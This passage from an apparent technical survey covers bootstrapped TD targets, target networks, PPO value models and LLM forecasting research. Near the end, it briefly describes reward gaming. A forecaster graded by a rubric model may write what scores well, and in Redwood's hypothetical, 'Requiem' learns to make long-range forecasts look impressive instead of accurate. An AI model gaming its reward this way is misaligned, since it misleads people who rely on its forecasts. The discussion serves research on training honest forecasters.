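Baird's star behaves differently, because the learner can set every prediction separately and a completed regression matches every target exactly. With γ = 0.99 and the same starting predictions as before (3 for the outer states and 12 for the inner one), the first round sets all six to 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Each later round reduces them all by 1%. The outer predictions get much worse at first, but all six approach the correct value of 0.

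Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, tested this on a version of the star with α = 0.01. The predictions diverged when the learner copied its weights after every update. They diverged more slowly with 5 or 10 updates between copies, and converged with 500 or more.

### What the convergence theorems require

The theory of target networks tries to say which of these two patterns to expect.

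Lee and He proved that the averaging and symmetric versions converge with probability 1, provided the learning rates decrease in the usual way. Their theorems cover linear predictions of discounted rewards under on-policy weighting, with training states drawn independently. Both versions reach the same fixed point as ordinary TD, so in this setting a target network doesn't change what the learner eventually predicts.

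For the periodic version, they bounded the error after a given number of rounds. In outline, after each round

new distance from the fixed point ≤ γ × old distance + error in that round's regression

With γ = 0.9, regression errors of the same size in every round add up to at most ten times that size. Ordinary TD already converges without target networks under on-policy weighting, so these results show only that adding them is safe there. In a simulation with ten states, the averaging version learned more slowly than TD at first but later had a smaller and less variable error. The periodic version was sensitive to the learning rates.

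Convergence is harder to guarantee under off-policy training. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved it for linear predictions by adding *ridge regularization* and a limit on how large the copy's weights can become. Ridge regularization is a penalty of strength η that pulls all the weights toward zero. The proof also requires the copy to change much more slowly than the main weights, and the inputs to be small enough relative to the penalty.

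In the flood example, ridge regularization changes the result of each round from 2γθ to

w = 2γθ / (1 + η)

The weight shrinks only if η is above 2γ − 1, which is 1 when γ = 1. A penalty that strong would seriously distort other forecasts. For example, if a program predicted an event that happens 90% of the time using one constant weight trained directly on outcomes, η = 1 would lower its forecast from 90% to 45%.

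Much weaker penalties can be enough on other problems. Zhang and colleagues tested a two-state process where the error of the ordinary TD fixed point becomes arbitrarily large when one state makes up about 71% of the training data. With η = 0.01, the error still rose sharply near that point, but with η = 0.02 or 0.03, it stayed small.

For prediction, a strong enough ridge penalty can guarantee convergence without a target network. In the flood example, ordinary TD also needs η above 2γ − 1, so the target network doesn't lower the threshold. Zhang and colleagues said it was unclear whether a target network could guarantee convergence without the penalty. In their tests on Baird's star, learning with a target network converged without the penalty, while standard methods diverged even with a mild one. The flood example with long warnings suggests that a target network alone can't guarantee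 convergence in general.

Fellows and colleagues extended the theory to nonlinear predictions, including neural networks. They found that the benefit of a target network depends on the learning rate. If the learning rate shrinks toward zero while k stays fixed, the target network doesn't affect whether training converges, because w barely moves before the next copy and the frozen target stays almost the same as the current one.

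With a constant learning rate, a target network can make an otherwise unstable method converge to a region around the fixed point, under two main conditions. Each round's regression, if run to completion, must bring the predictions closer to the fixed point, and the learner must make enough updates between copies. The weights keep varying within the region, and a smaller learning rate shrinks it.

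Suppose a completed regression leaves at most 85% of the error, while a single TD update can multiply the error by 1.5. With α = 0.1, their formula for k guarantees convergence with 28 updates between copies if the loss curves steeply in every direction (a smallest curvature of 1). If the smallest curvature is 0.1, the guarantee requires 275 updates.

In the flood example, no value of k is enough, because a completed regression multiplies the error by 2γ. For such cases, Fellows and colleagues proposed penalizing the difference between w and θ instead of the size of w. This penalty is zero when the two are equal, so it doesn't change the fixed point. They argue that a suitable penalty of this general kind can always make the method stable.

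The flood example seems to be an exception. With a penalty of strength η on the squared difference, each round multiplies the weight by

(2γ + η) / (1 + η)

This is above 1 for every η when γ is above 1/2, so a stronger penalty slows the growth but never reverses it. More complicated penalties that leave the ordinary TD update unchanged have the same problem in a one-weight program, unless they make the regression unstable.

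All three analyses assume discounting, apart from some results by Zhang and colleagues on average rewards. Forecasts of a single event have γ = 1, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. For example, Lee and He's bound doesn't shrink from one round to the next when γ = 1.

### Replacing target networks with normalization

Target networks slow learning, so several researchers have looked for other ways to keep it stable. *CrossQ* (2019) lists some early attempts, including a change to the TD update that limits how far a correction spreads between states. CrossQ itself keeps the ordinary TD method and adds *batch normalization*, which rescales the numbers inside a network using their average and spread over a batch of examples. Its designers found that careful use of batch normalization made target networks unnecessary.

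*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024; ICLR 2025) uses *layer normalization*, which rescales the numbers in a layer separately for each input. The paper proves that this kind of regularization can make TD learning converge without a target network or stored experience, even with off-policy data. Its algorithm, PQN, gathers experience from many copies of a game running in parallel. PQN performed about as well as more complicated methods on Atari and several other games, and trained up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN.

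A single transition shows one way rescaling can help. Suppose the flood program's inputs are a constant 1 and the alert level, giving (1, 1) for a watch and (1, 2) for a warning. Correcting the watch prediction moves the warning prediction 1.5 times as far, because (1 × 1 + 1 × 2)/(1 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 1.5, so the gap between the two predictions widens, as it did with one weight.

If the program first rescales each input to length 1, a simplified form of normalization, correcting the watch prediction moves the warning prediction only about 0.95 times as far, so the gap closes. In general, when two inputs have the same length, correcting the prediction for one moves the prediction for the other by at most the same amount. This argument covers one transition at a time, so it doesn't replace the proof for a whole network.

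In self-supervised learning, by contrast, Ponce and colleagues describe stop-gradient and moving averages as standard parts of the best current models.

Normalization changes only how corrections spread. If the rescaled flood program still trained only on watches, its two predictions would converge to a shared value that depended on the starting weights, no matter how often the river flooded.

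## Experiments with language models judging unfinished texts

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and can make a new prediction after each one. Someone reading a film review that begins "A touching movie" can already guess whether the reviewer liked the film, and every further word adds evidence. The right answer stays the same from the first word to the last, so this is a multi-step prediction problem with one step per token. Maystre and colleagues used this problem to compare training on bootstrapped targets with training on outcomes, keeping the models and texts the same.

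### A loss for classifying text as it arrives

Suppose a text has T tokens and belongs to one of K classes. After token t, the model gives each class a probability, and p_t is the list of these K numbers. The outcome z is also a list, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The usual method, *direct cross-entropy*, uses z as the target after every token. Maystre and colleagues instead use a target q_t, which they calculate backward from the end of the text:

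q_T = z

q_t = λ q_{t+1} + (1 − λ) p′_{t+1}

Here p′ is the prediction of a reference copy of the model, which stays fixed while the model learns from it. The loss for one text is

(1/T) Σ_t H(q_t, p_t), where H(q, p) = −Σ_k q_k log p_k

These targets are λ-returns, calculated separately for each class, and setting λ = 1 gives direct cross-entropy. The target after the last token is always the true label, so the loss depends on it for any λ.

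In the theoretical analysis, the learner minimizes this loss completely before it replaces the copy. Maystre and colleagues proved that this procedure converges for a table with one entry per state, and that its limit approaches the correct probabilities as the data grow. In the experiments, they calculated the targets with the model's current weights, applied stop-gradient, and updated the weights after each batch of texts. The method they tested is therefore closer to ordinary semi-gradient TD learning than to training with a target network. It takes little more time than direct cross-entropy, because the model produces all T predictions in a single pass over the text.

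Dividing by T gives every text the same total weight, so each token of a short text counts for more than each token of a long one. This can distort early predictions if length is related to the label. Suppose half the reviews are favorable and have 50 tokens each, and the other half are unfavorable and have 200. If the opening words don't indicate the label, the right prediction is 50% favorable, but the loss is lowest at (1/50) / (1/50 + 1/200) = 80%. Both methods divide by T, so this doesn't favor either of them, but it would matter to anyone who needed accurate probabilities.

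### Four text collections

Maystre and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters, from the OPT family, on four standard collections. OHSUMED contains medical abstracts in 23 categories, NEWSGROUPS contains messages from 20 online discussion groups, IMDB contains favorable and unfavorable film reviews, and AG-NEWS contains news articles on four topics. The table gives the percentage of unseen texts that the model classified correctly, first with direct cross-entropy and then with bootstrapped targets:

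| Collection | Training texts | Median tokens | λ | After 4 tokens | After 16 tokens | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED | 11,520 | 270 | 0.95 | 30.5 → 33.7 | 65.5 → 68.3 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| NEWSGROUPS | 11,314 | 373 | 0.98 | 27.7 → 33.4 | 40.1 → 44.7 | 89.0 → 88.5 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 221 | 0.80 | 63.5 → 64.7 | 74.7 → 75.7 | 94.4 → 94.9 |
| AG-NEWS | 120,000 | 51 | 0.90 | 80.0 → 81.4 | 92.6 → 93.0 | 94.8 → 95.0 |

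Bootstrapping improved accuracy after 4 and 16 tokens on all four collections, by 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points. On full texts the differences were under one point, and direct cross-entropy was slightly better on NEWSGROUPS. All figures are averages over ten training runs. Bootstrapping had one more setting to tune, λ, which may have helped it a little. But the researchers chose all settings by accuracy on full texts, so they didn't tune λ for short openings.

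They also trained separate models that each handled only one length, such as the first 16 tokens of each text. On NEWSGROUPS, the 16-token model reached 47.3%, compared with 44.7% for the bootstrapped model. In every other comparison at 4 or 16 tokens, the bootstrapped model did better, although it had to handle every length.

For full texts, the best λ was between 0.8 and 0.98, depending on the collection. The predictions in a token's target are on average 1/(1 − λ) tokens ahead of it, which is 5 to 50 tokens for these values. On OHSUMED, λ = 1 was not the best setting for any of the plotted opening lengths.

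With such values, the true label has almost no direct weight in the early targets. For an OHSUMED abstract of 270 tokens, the label's share of the target after four tokens is 0.95^266, or about one in a million. The model learned to classify four-token openings almost entirely from its own later predictions, but it did better than a model trained directly on the labels.

On OHSUMED, the researchers also trained models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A model trained with direct cross-entropy had to be about ten times larger to match the bootstrapped one. This comparison used one collection and three model sizes, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere. The researchers had a limited computing budget and left larger models as an open question.

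Their theory doesn't explain the gains either. It covers tables, where bootstrapping helps by pooling data from sequences that pass through the same states, as in Cheikhi and Russo's layered process. Here the state is the whole text so far, so a table would have no extra data to pool. The advantage must come from the network treating similar texts alike, and perhaps from softer targets, which may make it less likely to memorize labels. Maystre and colleagues report, as an informal observation, that the bootstrapped models seemed less prone to overfitting.

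They also found that the bootstrapped models' predictions changed less from one token to the next, which they took as a sign of greater consistency. But some changes are legitimate responses to new evidence, as in the two-day rain example, so smaller changes don't necessarily mean greater consistency. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the models hadn't stopped responding to the text.

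### Predicting whether a solution will be correct

Maystre and colleagues then applied the loss to solutions that a language model was still writing. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. In one of them, the solver must work out how much more money Evan needs for a $20 watch if he has $1 and David gives him $12. A *verifier* is a model that estimates the probability that a solution to such a problem is correct. A verifier that works on unfinished solutions can save computation, because a program can abandon the unpromising ones early.

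The researchers had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, write 32 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, then trained a second copy of the model as a verifier to tell them apart after every token. After eight tokens, the bootstrapped verifier ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one almost 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A verifier trained with direct cross-entropy did significantly worse on short openings.

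The researchers had the model generate the first ten tokens of twice as many solutions as they meant to finish, then dropped the half that the verifier ranked lower. The verifier then picked the best of the finished solutions. For the same accuracy, this took 23% to 33% fewer tokens than finishing every solution. The comparison shows how much stopping early with this verifier saves, so the bootstrapped loss may account for only part of the saving.

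The training set keeps one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, so half the training solutions to a problem are wrong even if the model solves it 95% of the time. The verifier therefore learns to rank solutions, but a predicted probability of 50% doesn't mean that a new solution has an even chance of being right.

### Value models in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses predictions of the same kind to train the model that writes the solutions. The model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens that led to better results than expected more likely. To decide what to expect, the widely used method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a *value model* to predict the final reward from each unfinished solution. It then estimates how much each token helped, called the token's *advantage*, as

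A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

where δ is the TD error. Adding the value model's own prediction to A_t gives the λ-return, which PPO commonly uses as the value model's next target. The same λ then affects two separate things, what the value model learns from and how PPO judges the tokens.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when solutions contain a long chain of thought (CoT). With the common setting λ = 0.95, the model's solutions became much shorter soon after training began, and its math scores fell. The researchers gave two reasons, both concerning the value model.

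One problem is that developers often initialize a value model from a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses and gives low scores to unfinished ones. Suppose such a model's score rises from 0.2 near the start of a solution to 0.6 at the end, although the expected reward was 0.6 all along. The TD errors are then positive on average, so PPO credits tokens with raising the expected reward when they didn't. This false credit was largest for early tokens, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that it pushed the language model toward short solutions.

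The other was that the final reward fades with distance. Its weight in the target for a token 100 places before the end is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. *VAPO* (2025), a later paper also from ByteDance, describes value updates on long solutions as "almost entirely bootstrapped" and therefore dependent on badly biased estimates.

Yuan and colleagues addressed the problem by training the value model on full outcomes (λ = 1), first while the writing model stayed fixed and then throughout later training. They used a λ slightly below 1 to compute the advantages. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a model with 32 billion parameters solved 5.6% of problems in a single attempt when trained with ordinary PPO and 41.9% with the corrected version. GRPO, which has no value model and compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem, scored 35.8%.

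The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two causes, so it isn't clear evidence against bootstrapping. A version with the pretrained value model but without separate λ settings scored 29.4%. If that version used λ = 0.95 throughout, the drop from 41.9% measures the harm from bootstrapped value targets. However, the paper reports the same scores on AIME and a science test for a run in which the value model learned from full outcomes and the advantages also used λ = 1. The 29.4% may therefore come from a run without any bootstrapping.

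Training worked better when the advantages used some bootstrapping. With the value model trained on outcomes, the AIME score was 41.3% when the advantages used λ = 0.95, 41.9% with λ = 0.99, and 29.4% with λ = 1. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noisy targets do less harm when fitting a value model by regression than when updating the writing model.

*VAPO* keeps λ = 1 for the value model and adjusts the λ for advantages to the length l of each solution:

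λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.05, for example, a solution of 1,000 tokens gets λ = 0.98 and one of 10,000 gets 0.998. The advantage's average lookahead then stays at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. A forecaster has to make the same adjustment when switching from daily to hourly forecasts. *VAPO* reached 60.4% on AIME 2024, but it combines this choice of λ with several other changes to PPO, so the score doesn't measure the effect of λ alone.

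### When outcome-trained value models are poor

A value model trained only on full outcomes can still be poor. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) examined such a model in *VinePPO*. To estimate the true chance of success at each step of a solution, they had the language model finish the solution from that step 256 times and counted how often it succeeded.

The researchers then gave the value model five possible next steps and checked whether it rated highest the one with the best chance of success. Picking at random would be right one time in five, and for most of training the value model did little better. Its errors also grew as solutions went on. The researchers suspect that it had memorized typical openings and couldn't generalize to later steps, which vary more.

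The same value model looked well trained by a standard measure, accounting for 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes. The two findings are compatible. If the language model almost always solves half the problems and almost never solves the other half, a value model can account for nearly all the variation by telling the two groups of problems apart and ignoring the steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so the steps within a single solution give a value model little to learn from.

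Their own method, VinePPO, has no value model. At each step, it has the language model finish the solution nine times and uses the average reward as the value. This gave higher accuracy than PPO on two collections of math problems with both models they tested (1.1 and 7 billion parameters). Each round of training took up to five times longer with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one, but VinePPO needed fewer rounds, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger.

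*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how such methods assign credit, cautions that feeding the unfinished text back into the model may not restore the exact state it was in when it wrote that text. The averages are unbiased only for solutions restarted in this way, and only if the repeated attempts are independent.

The value model in these experiments didn't bootstrap, so its failure doesn't count against bootstrapping. But the failure does show a problem that a bootstrapping learner would face. If later predictions are no better than earlier ones, training the earlier ones toward them passes on errors instead of evidence.

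*TDRM* (2025) uses bootstrapping for language-model reasoning. It trains a model to score each reasoning step, using TD targets that look several steps ahead, and adds these scores to the reward from checking the final answer. The model that writes the reasoning is therefore still trained partly on whether its answers are correct. The scores had smaller TD errors and changed less between steps than those of a comparison model. But a model that gave every step the same score would do even better on both measures, so these results are weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

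### Why bootstrapping helped in one setting and not the other

The outcome's shrinking weight in early targets can't be the whole explanation. Maystre and colleagues used λ = 0.95 on OHSUMED, the same value that Yuan and colleagues blame for PPO's trouble, and the label's direct weight in the early targets was practically zero there too.

Part of the difficulty is how far information from the label has to travel. With λ = 0.95, a target draws on predictions 20 tokens ahead on average, so the information needs about 14 steps to cross a medical abstract of 270 tokens and about 400 to cross a solution of 8,000 tokens. Each step relies on a prediction that may be wrong, and each can take many updates. Shared weights shorten the process, but nobody knows by how much.

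The supply of outcomes also differs. A classifier sees the same 11,000 labels repeatedly, so the noise in them doesn't average out. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new solutions for the checker to score, so a value model gets fresh outcomes throughout training. Bootstrapping reduces noise but adds bias, which makes it less worthwhile as outcomes accumulate. The four text collections fit this pattern, since the gains after 16 tokens were largest on the two with the fewest training texts and smallest on the one with the most. However, the collections also differ in length and number of classes.

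Unlike a classifier's mistakes, a value model's mistakes affect the texts it is later given, because they change what the language model writes next. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a biased value model led to shorter solutions before it had time to improve, and pretraining the value model prevented this collapse in length. The language model also keeps changing, which changes the correct values, so old predictions become poor targets even if they were once accurate.

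PPO also needs a different kind of accuracy than classification or verification. A classifier succeeds if the right class gets the highest score, and a verifier succeeds if it ranks solutions well. PPO depends on the difference between predictions at neighboring tokens, which is usually tiny, so an error too small to change a classification can be much larger than that difference.

A forecaster that only predicts resembles the classifier in some of these respects. Its mistakes don't usually affect the event, and it may have few outcomes to learn from.

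### Consistency with few labels or none

A consistency loss compares a model's predictions with each other, so researchers can apply it where labels are scarce. *Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (Gögl, Xing and Yau, 2026) did this for data that arrive in parts. In the paper's example, a hospital model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 30% from temperature, heart rate and blood pressure. If the model's estimates for such patients average 45% after laboratory tests, the first estimate was inconsistent with the later ones.

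Their penalty is the square of this inconsistency, the distance between the first estimate and the average of the later ones. Calculating it without also penalizing legitimate changes runs into the double-sampling problem, because each patient has only one set of laboratory results. Gögl and colleagues get around this with an *imputer*, a second network that learns to fill in missing data at random. It completes the same patient's record twice, independently. If u is the first estimate, and v_a and v_b are the estimates from the two completed records, the penalty is

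(u − v_a)(u − v_b)

For the correct forecasts in the earlier rain example (50% on Monday, then 90% or 10% on Tuesday), this product is 0.16 when the two Tuesday forecasts agree and −0.16 when they differ, so it averages to zero.

The result depends on the imputer. If the imputer generated the promising kind of Tuesday 70% of the time, the later forecasts would average 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the penalty would pull Monday's correct forecast of 50% up toward 66%.

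Constant predictions satisfy the condition, so the researchers added a second loss to the penalty. In some experiments this loss compared predictions with class labels, and in others, which had no labels, it trained the model to reconstruct its input. They also tried taking the later estimates from a slowly updated copy of the model, as in a target network.

The experiments used time series, tables and images, with 20% to 95% of the input hidden. With labels, the best version of the penalty raised average accuracy from 15% to 39% on pen-drawn characters and from 87% to 89% on recognizing human activities. On a simulated time series where only the beginning was visible, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.04. Gains without labels were mostly smaller. On one image collection, training the imputer without the penalty gave better results (32.4%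 against 31.1% with it).

These comparisons probably overstate the penalty's benefit. The researchers tried four versions of it and calculated the gain from the best one on each dataset. The baseline model learned only from complete inputs, so only the penalty trained the predictor on incomplete ones. Maystre and colleagues made a harder comparison, against direct cross-entropy, which trains the model on the true label after every token. Gögl and colleagues didn't test language models, although they suggest pretraining such models as a promising use.

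Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether a language model's predictions are consistent, using a method called *prompted predictive resampling*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the options before each answer. If the model were consistent, the average of these probabilities over many runs of the whole exercise would stay the same from one answer to the next.

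Instead, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. For example, option B might start at 40% and average 60% from the sixth answer on. (Falck and colleagues found similar violations in 2024, using artificial tasks such as generating random numbers.) A stable average is necessary for consistency but not sufficient, because upward drift after some sequences of answers could cancel downward drift after others.

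Kim and colleagues largely prevented the drift by first collecting five independent answers to the ordinary question and adding them to the prompt. They also fine-tuned models with a loss that enforces the consistency condition, to make the probabilities stable from the start. They report that this greatly reduced drift and improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

This differs from TD learning on medical abstracts, where a model gains evidence about an abstract's category as it reads more of the text. A model that rereads its own answers to a question learns nothing new about the question, so there is no general reason to expect its tenth set of probabilities to be more accurate than its first.

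The condition also depends only on the model's own answers, so a model that assigns 90% probability to a wrong option in every answer satisfies it perfectly. Adding five of that model's answers to the prompt would tend to keep its estimate at 90%.

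## Training language models to forecast world events

A question about world events has fixed wording and a deadline, such as "Will the central bank cut rates by December?" On each of several dates, a forecaster reads the news available by then and states a probability. Someone later *resolves* the question by checking what happened against its written rules and recording the outcome. All the forecasts concern the same event, so this is a multi-step prediction problem. The forecaster could learn from the outcome or from its own later forecasts.

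A language model runs searches, opens a few of the available articles and forecasts from those. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the model's shortfall into an information gap, which is the loss from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, which is the loss from stating the wrong probability given the evidence it did find. A model that searches badly on Tuesday can have less evidence than it had on Monday, even though more news is available.

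### Training on outcomes

Nearly every published method scores forecasts against the outcome, which is the Monte Carlo case. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 yes/no questions generated from news. The model reads articles from before the forecast date, reasons in writing, and then gives a probability. Its reward is the log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

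The model writes four separate forecasts for each question. GRPO then makes the reasoning behind a forecast more likely if the forecast's reward was above the average of the four, and less likely if it was below.

Suppose the four forecasts are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the true chance is 70%. If the event happens, the 80% forecast scores best, at 0.22 above the average of the four. If it doesn't happen, the 80% forecast scores worst, at 0.50 below average. The 70% forecast scores best over many such questions, but only by about 0.03 above average, so a single outcome can reward the wrong forecast.

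Turtel and colleagues tested the result on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus and on 500 generated questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened:

| Forecaster | Metaculus: Brier score | Calibration error | Generated questions: Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
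| Median of seven untrained forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat an untrained one seven times its size. However, the starting point was low, since answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. Part of the gain may come from learning something simple, such as how often these questions resolve yes.

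In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (March 2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes starting from a stronger model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b. It trained the model on about 10,000 questions, with the Brier score as the reward. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Always answering 18.8%, the share of yes answers in the previous tournament, would have scored only 22.3, so the model did much more than learn a base rate. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

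Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model do its own searching during training, on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. A gap of 0.002 on 265 questions is too small to say which forecaster is better, so the saving is the more convincing result. (In 2025, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had already reported that a 14-billion-parameter model could match or surpass the frontier models of the time.)

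Standard GRPO has a feature that distorts probabilities: it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. In the example with four forecasts, that figure is about 0.18 if the event happens and 0.34 if it doesn't. Dividing by it makes non-events count for less. According to a formula that Ye and colleagues derived for large groups, the forecast that training favors becomes

(0.7 / 0.175) / (0.7 / 0.175 + 0.3 / 0.343) ≈ 0.82

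for an event with a 70% chance. In their experiments, the division made probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the model's top choice was right. They leave it out, as do Mantic and the *Future-as-Label* team.

### Getting outcomes without waiting

These projects all used questions that had already resolved, with outcomes dated after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends. The developers could therefore use outcomes the model had not seen, without waiting for events to unfold. The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolve within days to several weeks of the forecast date, but the developers already have the outcomes when training starts.

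The main risk is that the model reads information published after the forecast date. Turtel and colleagues exclude articles with a missing or ambiguous publication date, and they use a separate model that never sees the forecasts to look up the outcomes. Ye and colleagues restrict searches to a dated news archive, and Afifi and colleagues filter search results, web pages and financial data in several layers. Mantic gathers and stores the research for each question in advance. But its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, so training could have taught the model about events that happened after the test forecasts.

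Some systems wait for the outcomes of real events. In FutureWorld, a model researches open questions and receives its reward once they resolve (Xu et al., 2026, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*). *OpenForecaster* was instead trained on questions made from daily news. Its developers rejected FutureWorld's approach because they would have had to wait at least weeks for a useful signal.

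For long-range forecasts, testing a model on questions that have already resolved can't replace waiting for the outcome. *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (FutureSearch, 2026) explains that testing a ten-year forecast on a past question requires a forecast date ten years ago. Every current model has been trained on text about those ten years, so it would be recalling what happened rather than forecasting it.

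### One outcome for several forecasts

Ye and colleagues had their model forecast the same event on several dates and scored each forecast against the final outcome. In the terms used earlier, this is λ = 1 with several steps per sequence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 3,965 event-date pairs covering 1,028 events, then compared it with a version trained on only one date per event.

Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the possible answers, so it gives yes/no questions twice the usual figure. The untrained model scored 0.731, the single-date version 0.668, and the version trained on several dates 0.626. The advantage of using several dates was largest for early forecasts:

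| Time left until resolution | Reduction in Brier score from using several dates |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

Both versions learned from the same 1,028 outcomes, so the gain came from pairing each outcome with the evidence available on several dates. To show a benefit of its own, bootstrapping would need to beat the version trained on several dates. An improvement over single-date training would not be enough, because training on outcomes alone can also produce that gain.

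The trained model improved on the untrained one more by stating better probabilities than by finding better articles. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. It scored 0.035 better when neither model had any articles, so less than half of the 0.06 gain came from using evidence better. The articles the trained model found also improved other models' forecasts, but only by 0.011 to 0.016.

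The researchers also let the model carry a notebook from one date to the next, but its forecasts were slightly worse than when it started afresh each time. They write that a plausible reason is that training rewards each date separately, so the model gets no credit for a note that helps a later forecast. They leave the problem of assigning credit across dates to future work.

### Market prices as targets

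A prediction market provides an estimate of an event's probability before the outcome is known. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens sells for 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small Qwen models to match market prices on the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions. Each price came from the same moment as the news summary the model read, so it contained no later information, and training on it wasn't TD learning. Training reduced the smallest model's cross-entropy relative to the prices from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures measure how closely the models agreed with the market, not how well they predicted events.

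Levy chose prices because outcomes are noisy, and he tested the effect of that noise with grade-school math problems. He treated each answer as a probability, so an answer of 40 meant a 40% chance of a yes. A model rewarded for being close to the correct answer solved about 75% of the problems. When the reward instead depended on a random yes or no drawn with that probability, the model solved about 65%, slightly below the 67.5% for a model rewarded only for correct formatting. On real resolved questions, the models he trained on outcomes ended up predicting 50% every time.

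These results make outcome training look worse than it is. Levy later added a note that he regretted dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which he believes weakened the outcome-based results. Larger models trained on more questions have since learned well from outcomes alone.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market prices will find it hard to beat the market, and recommends combining prices with outcomes. One suggestion is to add a penalty for differing from the market. With the log score and a suitable penalty of weight c, this moves the forecast toward

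(z + c × price) / (1 + c)

When c = 1, the target is 80% if the price is 60% and the event happens. Like the λ-return, this target mixes a prediction with the outcome, but the prediction comes from people rather than from the model.

Tuesday's price could also serve as the target for Monday's forecast. The model's weights don't affect the price, so correcting the forecast wouldn't push the target away the way it did in the flood example. But if the market is temporally consistent, Tuesday's price will on average equal Monday's. Training toward Tuesday's price would then lead to the same forecasts as training toward Monday's, but with more noise. Tuesday's price could be the better target if prices drift predictably, or if the model responds to news before traders do.

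No published experiment seems to have trained forecasts of real events toward later market prices, or toward later forecasts by the same model.

### Learning while the question is open

The closest published system, Milkyway, edits written advice rather than the model's weights. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*. Milkyway returns to the same unresolved question on several dates, each time recording its forecast, its reasons, the evidence it checked and what remains uncertain. An editing step compares these records and may add or revise a short piece of advice, such as a factor to watch or a reason to stay uncertain. This step is not allowed to store the predicted answer or the evidence itself. Milkyway uses the advice in its next forecast. After the question resolves, it checks the advice against the outcome to decide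 what to keep.

Wei and colleagues report that the gains came from the advice rather than from repeated forecasting alone. Like TD learning, Milkyway learns from the difference between two forecasts, but it uses that difference to improve the next forecast. TD learning uses it to improve the earlier forecast, so that the model does better on future questions at that stage.

Another way to avoid waiting for outcomes is to grade the reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used 680 questions that were still open during training, so no search could reveal the answers. A second language model graded each segment of the forecaster's work against a rubric. This gives an immediate reward, but the forecaster may learn to write what scores well instead of what turns out to be true.

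### Recursive forecasting

*Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research in April 2026, addresses this problem. Arun imagines a model in 2032, called Requiem, whose forecasts are excellent up to a month ahead. In August, its developers ask it about the presidential election on November 7. It gives a polished answer, but events don't develop as its reasoning suggested.

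The cause is Requiem's training, in which its developers always rewarded it soon after it answered. They could therefore use real outcomes only for questions that resolved within about a month, and they relied on another model's immediate judgment for questions that took longer to resolve. Requiem may be able to forecast the election well, but it has learned to make long-range answers look impressive.

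Recursive forecasting replaces the three-month question with a chain of one-month questions, in which the model predicts its own next answer. Suppose the developers ask about one candidate's chance of winning and use squared error as the penalty:

| Date | What the model predicts | Answer | What the developers compare it with | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Its September 7 answer | 55% | 60% | 0.0025 |
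| September 7 | Its October 7 answer | 60% | 70% | 0.01 |
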